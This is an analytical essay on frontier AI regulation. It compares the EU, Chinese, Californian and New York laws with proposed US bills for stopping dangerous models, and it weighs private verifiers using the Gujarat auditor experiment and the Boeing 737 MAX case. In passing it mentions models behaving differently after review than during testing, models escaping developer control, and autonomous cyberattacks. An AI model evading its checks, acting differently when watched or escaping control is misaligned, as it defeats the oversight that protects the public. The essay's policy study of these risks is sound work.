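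This evidence comes mostly from interviews, so it can't show how common the practice is. If the questions cover a danger well, the regulator wants developers to train their models to handle them, so preparation isn't always evasion. It becomes a problem when the model behaves differently after the review. Officials could check for this by repeating the tests on the public service without warning. They would need to look for excessive refusals as well as forbidden answers, but they have less reason to look for refusals if their superiors care mainly about forbidden answers.

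### California and New York enforce the developer's own promises

California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, leaves most of the judgement to the developer. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect their model weights and use outside assessors. The law doesn't set a minimum level of safety for any of these subjects.

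The developer in the opening example could therefore write the same 20 percent limit into its Californian framework. If its model scores 25 percent and it releases the model anyway, it breaks the law. But it could raise the limit to 30 percent before the release, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days of the change. The attorney general can't reject the justification for being weak. A developer that has signed the EU code would find this harder, because the code tries to prevent such late changes.

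SB 53 sets some rules that the developer can't write for itself. The developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that secretly rigged its network test could therefore be breaking the law even if it followed every step in its framework.

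Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. A $1 million fine would hardly affect a decision about a valuable model, though a public finding that the company broke its own safety promises might worry its customers and insurers.

Comparing conduct with a published document can still require judgement. In February 2026 Fortune reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it had complied, and called its own wording of the requirement ambiguous. If a court resolved such ambiguities in developers' favour, developers would have even more reason to make vague promises. The attorney general could reduce that incentive by asking developers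 to clarify ambiguous promises before a release, but the law doesn't oblige them to answer.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". State officials, and eventually a court, would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it using SB 53 as a template. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework.

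New York kept a few differences. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeated violations can cost up to $3 million. The law also creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. The office can write regulations, so it may demand more information than the statute lists. It can't inspect developers the way the department inspects banks, or stop a release. But permanent staff who read every framework could learn which promises are unusually weak and say so in their public reports, which might embarrass a developer into strengthening its promises.

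### What each law rewards officials for doing

An EU official can quickly show that a developer left a section out of its report, but showing that the developer's 20 percent limit was too high takes experts, access to the model and perhaps years in court. With so few staff, the AI Office may drift towards checking that reports are complete, although its powers go much further. The state laws create the same tendency by design. An attorney general who wants to win will pick a case in which a developer broke a precise promise, even if another developer's vague promise conceals a greater danger.

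In China, a local official who approves a chatbot that insults the leadership has much more to fear than one who delays a harmless product. Provincial governments also want their AI companies to succeed, so the same official may help a local company prepare for review. A second review in Beijing limits this favouritism, but it won't correct excessive caution, because the officials there fear the same political blame.

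| Law | How precise the duty is | Who fills the gaps | What officials check | Likely incentive for officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, with more detailed steps in a voluntary code | The developer first, then the AI Office, subject to the courts | Documents and incident reports, and the model itself if officials decide to evaluate it | Request information and check reports, and avoid a contested restriction unless an incident makes inaction risky |
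| China's generative AI measures | Broad political and social aims, with numerical tests in a technical standard | Provincial and central officials | Training data, test results and answers to officials' own questions | Avoid blame for a forbidden answer, while helping favoured companies through the process |
| California's SB 53 | Precise deadlines for reports, but few limits on what a framework must promise | The developer | Whether the developer published its framework, followed it and told the truth | Pursue clear breaches of specific promises |
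| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | The developer, with some room for the state to add requirements by regulation | Much the same as in California | Build expertise by comparing frameworks, but enforce mainly the clearest promises |

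## Should an agency, a private verifier or a court decide whether a model is stopped?

No US statute lets a federal official stop a frontier model simply because it is dangerous, so the Commerce Secretary used export law when he acted against Fable 5 in June 2026. Members of Congress and Anthropic have since proposed remedies. Some proposals would let an official stop a model and defend the decision afterwards. Others would require the official to persuade a judge first, or the developer to get permission before release. Most of the proposals also rely on private verifiers to find the danger, so the results would depend heavily on who chooses and pays the verifiers.

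### Who could stop a model

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the most detailed proposal in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident also has to be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The procedure has four steps:

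1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing in the department, which must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
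3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the appeals court there. The order stays in force unless the judge suspends it.

The burden of proof therefore shifts from the Secretary, who bears it at the hearing, to the developer, who has to show in court that the order was arbitrary or unlawful. Courts can't examine the evidence for a provisional order until a final order follows, so if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, no court ever examines that evidence. The Secretary also doesn't have to publish a provisional order, so an official could use the 45 days to extract concessions and then let the order lapse.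 Two provisions limit this tactic. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and congressional committees must receive a copy of every order within three days.

The bill also gives the Secretary a reason not to publish methods for technical assessments, because a final order needs an assessment only if the Secretary has published such methods. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but can ignore the advice.

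No other official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June would be unenforceable if it rested on that ground. Officials could still give a different reason, such as preventing exports to a foreign army, and a court would have to decide what their real reason was.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, gives the first decision to a judge. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The bill uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage as the FRONTIER Act, but the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

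Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, would instead require AI companies to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more. Developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could directly order a shutdown.

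Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has a narrower bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for organizations that use AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such standards can make an attack less damaging, but they don't determine whether a developer may release a model. By contrast, *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that models must pass a substantive evaluation before they reach the public, and that the government should run the evaluations at first because no independent market for them exists yet.

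| Proposal | Who acts first | Required finding | Who has to prove it | How long the stop lasts | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, preliminary at first and then in writing | The Secretary at the hearing, the developer in court | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | The department, then federal courts after a final order |
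| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce, by asking a judge | Foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three sources | Commerce | As long as the judge orders | The judge, before the stop begins |
| Mandatory review, as ARI proposes | The government's testers | Dangerous capabilities without adequate safeguards | Depends on the standard the government writes | Until the developer adds adequate safeguards | Courts, under ordinary administrative law |
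| Jayapal's charters | Officials who withhold approval | High-risk system not shown to be safe | The developer | Until officials approve the system | Courts, unless Congress provides otherwise |

These differences matter most while the facts are in dispute. Suppose a week's delay does society 20 units of harm, and a week on the market would do 500 if the warning is right. Keeping the model off the market is then worthwhile if the warning has more than a 4 percent chance of being right. At 30 percent, the expected harm from a week of release is 150, but a judge who requires proof that a danger is more likely than not would leave the model on the market. However, a timid or vindictive official could use the same arithmetic to justify stopping a model on weak evidence. A judge with lifetime tenure also has much less to fear from a developer's friends in the White House than the Secretary does.

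However, a judge can't act if the Secretary never asks for a stop. Under Anthropic's draft, the Secretary would still decide whether to start a case, and the president could dismiss a Secretary who started one. Court approval would therefore protect developers from unjustified stops without protecting the public from inaction. Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, because the federal government had intervened against it twice that year.

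### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law, and the FRONTIER Act was being revised. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version but not the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers. The new version would let stronger state laws survive, and it would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

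Unless Congress acted in the last weeks of the year, the bill would expire with that Congress in early January and someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats had won majorities in both chambers, but President Trump could veto whatever they passed. Jayapal's proposal remained a framework without a bill.

After its draft AI safety bill leaked, Anthropic promised lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Critics also objected that the draft made a dangerous model harder to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

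On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline that went further than the draft. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests, and federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed. The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain limits without corresponding improvements in safety. Amodei also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones. Officials could check compliance with this precise rule from a developer's computer logs, without judging whether the model is safe. The capability limits would require much more judgement, and the outline did not specify who would set them.

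### Did the developer keep its promises, and were they good enough?

The FRONTIER Act requires developers to hire one or two kinds of private checker, depending on their size. A "large" developer has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed IVO to assess whether the framework is adequate.

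For the developer that promised not to release any model that breaks into a test network in more than 20 percent of attempts, the auditor looks up the score. If it was 25 percent and the developer released the model anyway, the auditor reports a deviation, and a second auditor with the same records would almost certainly agree. The IVO has to decide whether 20 percent was a sensible limit and whether the network was hard enough to break into. The bill defines "adequate" as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Applying that definition requires the probability of a catastrophe, which nobody can yet measure, so competent IVOs could give very different answers.

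An auditor is therefore rewarded for finding clear mistakes and has little reason to mention that a promise is weak. A company can make the audit easier by promising less, although the Under Secretary would issue minimum requirements for frameworks. An IVO can object to the promise, but it may lose the client if it does. Suppose the client is worth 50 units in future fees, and a critical report has a 40 percent chance of ending the contract, for an expected loss of 20. If the IVO instead writes a favourable report on an inadequate framework, it has a 1 percent chance of losing its licence, worth 300, for an expected loss of 3. An IVO that cares only about money would write the favourable report.

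The bill tries to change this calculation. At least every six months, the IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for a softer version first. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence of an IVO whose verified models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This exception is fair, but it rewards an IVO for listing every conceivable weakness, as supervisors did at Silicon Valley Bank.

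The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which may make them more willing to give an honest opinion in an uncertain field. However, an IVO can be sued only for wilful misconduct, and one that met its obligations and followed the government's guidance can't be guilty of that, even if its judgement was poor.

A critical report would also have limited consequences. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about each recommendation, and it must publish a redacted version of the report. But the bill doesn't penalize a developer just for having an inadequate framework, so the IVO relies mainly on the prospect of public embarrassment to get the framework fixed. Regulations could, however, make corrective action compulsory in some circumstances, and an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

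### The case for private regulators

The idea of licensing such bodies owes much to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies that regulate themselves answer to nobody. In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Developers must hire one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcomes.

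A private regulator would avoid some of the obstacles that AI agencies face. It can pay testers more than a government salary, replace an outdated test without months of public comments, and raise money from investors to develop new tests. In the delegation model, it should have a lower uncertainty *u* than an agency with few experts. Its bias *b* depends on what it has to do to win customers.

Hadfield and Clark recognize that regulators could compete by being lenient, so their proposal relies on the government to monitor results. That works where results appear quickly. If a government licensed private regulators for self-driving cars, it could compare the crash rates of the cars each one oversaw and revoke the licenses of the worst regulators. With catastrophes from frontier models, there may be no results to compare until one has happened. Competition is also hard to sustain when only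 a few companies develop frontier models. A private regulator with two clients could lose half its income if one leaves.

The scheme is more promising if the government measures the regulators' work in other ways. It could give each regulator a model with a planted flaw, or have a second regulator repeat some tests. But the government would need officials skilled enough to design these exercises, so using private regulators would reduce the number of experts it needs, but it would still need some.

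### When Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

Before the experiment on factory inspections, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had studied private auditors in Gujarat. The state required some polluting factories to hire an auditor each year to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories.

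In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants soon afterwards, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

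Random checks worked better here than in the later inspection experiment because false reports were common, while extreme polluters were rare. A random back-check therefore had a good chance of finding a false report.

The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of the Gujarat system. The developer still chooses its IVO, and the bill leaves the details of conflicts of interest and funding to regulations. The Under Secretary may, but need not, order another assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which would work as a back-check. In the earlier example, random assignment would remove the IVO's expected loss of 20 from writing a critical report. If back-checks were used instead and caught one in eight unjustified favourable reports, the expected cost of such a report to the IVO would rise from 3 to 37.5, more than the 20 it would expect to lose by being critical.

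Anthropic's October draft is weaker on this point. It lets developers pay evaluators as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. But an auditor paid this way can still give a favourable report because it hopes to be hired again. The draft also lets evaluators register without meeting licensing standards. According to Stanciuc, Bullock said evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

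The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It also concerned smoke readings, which a second technician could repeat. Similarly, another team could check an IVO's claim that a model broke into a network in 25 percent of attempts. But the IVO's claim that 20 percent is an acceptable limit is a judgement, so a back-check could reveal a disagreement without settling who was right.

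### The checks that Boeing did on itself

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. These employees stay on the company's payroll but represent the agency when they approve a design. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and that by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

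The aircraft's MCAS software could push the nose down automatically. Boeing designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. Each activation relied on a single sensor. Key FAA officials didn't know how powerful the revised system was, and two Boeing pilots misled the agency about it. Faulty sensor readings set off the software before the crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019.

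A House committee later published an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 percent of the Boeing representatives who responded reported potential undue pressure. Some feared what would happen if they complained. Congress responded in 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who do delegated work and forbidding companies to interfere with them.

Delegation alone doesn't explain the crashes. Manufacturers had done delegated work for decades while flying became much safer, and the FAA would have needed far more engineers to check everything itself. It kept the legal power to refuse the aircraft, but it had delegated so much that some of its officials no longer knew what to ask.

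An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's representatives because its staff would not work for the developer. The FRONTIER Act also addresses late design changes by requiring the IVO to report within seven days of concluding that a model's new abilities invalidate an earlier favourable finding. But the IVO can report only what it learns, and developers constantly retrain and adjust their models. Amodei's embedded evaluators, with access similar to an employee's, would be more likely to notice such changes. They would also spend every day with the company's engineers, so the government should decide how long they stay and who evaluates their work.

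### What this means for the state proposals

California's SB 813, in its early 2025 version, came closest to Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in injury lawsuits. Certification was voluntary, so this protection was the main reason to seek it. But developers could choose their certifier, and a certificate from a lenient body would have given the same protection as one from a strict body. The attorney general would have had to catch the lenient bodies, probably without a catastrophe to expose them. The Gujarat system suggests granting the protection only when the state assigns the certifier.

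AB 1405, another California proposal from 2025, would regulate auditors rather than models. It would require them to enrol with the state and follow standards of conduct, and would let people report misconduct. A register makes it harder for an auditor with a bad record to find new clients who don't know about it. But it needs back-checks to supply it with evidence, because most false reports in Gujarat would never have led to a complaint. The factory was happy with them, and nobody else could check the readings.

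Illinois passed SB 315, a law on frontier models, in 2026. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists it alongside California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as a law that the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to override. Whether an outside audit is done under state or federal law, the evidence from Gujarat gives little reason to trust a clean report if the developer picks the auditor and the government never repeats the auditor's work. Illinois could begin cheaply by repeating a random sample of the technical checks, which doesn't require agreement on what counts as adequate safety.

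Overriding state laws too early could also leave nobody checking developers. The July bill doesn't delay its ban on new state duties, but very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to do the work. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, supports the bill but wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

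### A warning two days before release

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a model on Friday. On Wednesday its verifier concludes that the model could break into the control systems of regional electricity networks and cause billions of dollars of damage. The developer replies that the test network lacked ordinary defences, and both sides have some evidence.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier must refer the matter to the Secretary as soon as practicable and within 72 hours. A verifier that used the full 72 hours would report on Saturday, a day after the release. The 72 hours start only when the verifier "determines" that the risk is imminent, so a verifier afraid of losing its client can delay the referral by continuing to test.

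If the referral arrives on Wednesday, the Secretary can issue a provisional order before Friday. The order could allow the release but restrict the model's cyber abilities to named customers, which would cost the developer less and reduce the Secretary's fear of being blamed for overreacting. If the developer asks for a hearing the same day, it should have a decision within 30 days. The Secretary can also do nothing, because the bill requires only that the Secretary consider the referral, and courts rarely review a decision not to act. The developer could then release the model on schedule.

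Anthropic's October draft would probably be slower. According to *Anthropic предложила запретить властям США блокировать ИИ-модели без решения суда* (2026), the evaluator's 72 hours run from the end of its evaluation. Commerce would then have to prepare a case and find a judge. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours, but this judge would have to assess a technical dispute that the department had only just heard about. If the judge wanted a proper hearing first, the release would go ahead on Friday. The following week, the judge could still halt a model running on the developer's computers but couldn't recall published weights.

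Under ARI's mandatory review or Jayapal's charters, the developer couldn't release the model until it had passed the required evaluation. A late warning would give officials a reason to test again, so a false alarm could delay a safe model for weeks, particularly if the agency had few testers and no deadline. Under Jayapal's framework, inspectors could also shut the model down if the warning came after its release.

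Gottheimer's standards might have led the electricity companies to protect their systems better, but wouldn't affect Friday's launch. Under SB 813, the private body could refuse a certificate, but the developer could still release the model without the legal protection. An auditor enrolled under AB 1405 could report the danger but couldn't stop the release. Under Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the private regulator could stop the release if the government had given licensed regulators that power. The developer might then look for a more lenient regulator, so the government would have to forbid switching while a dispute was open.

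None of these procedures would establish whether the verifier was right. Someone with full access to the model would have to repeat the attack before Friday on a network with realistic defences. The Commerce Department's testing center might be able to do this if its staff already knew the model and had such a network ready, but the FRONTIER Act provides no money for either.
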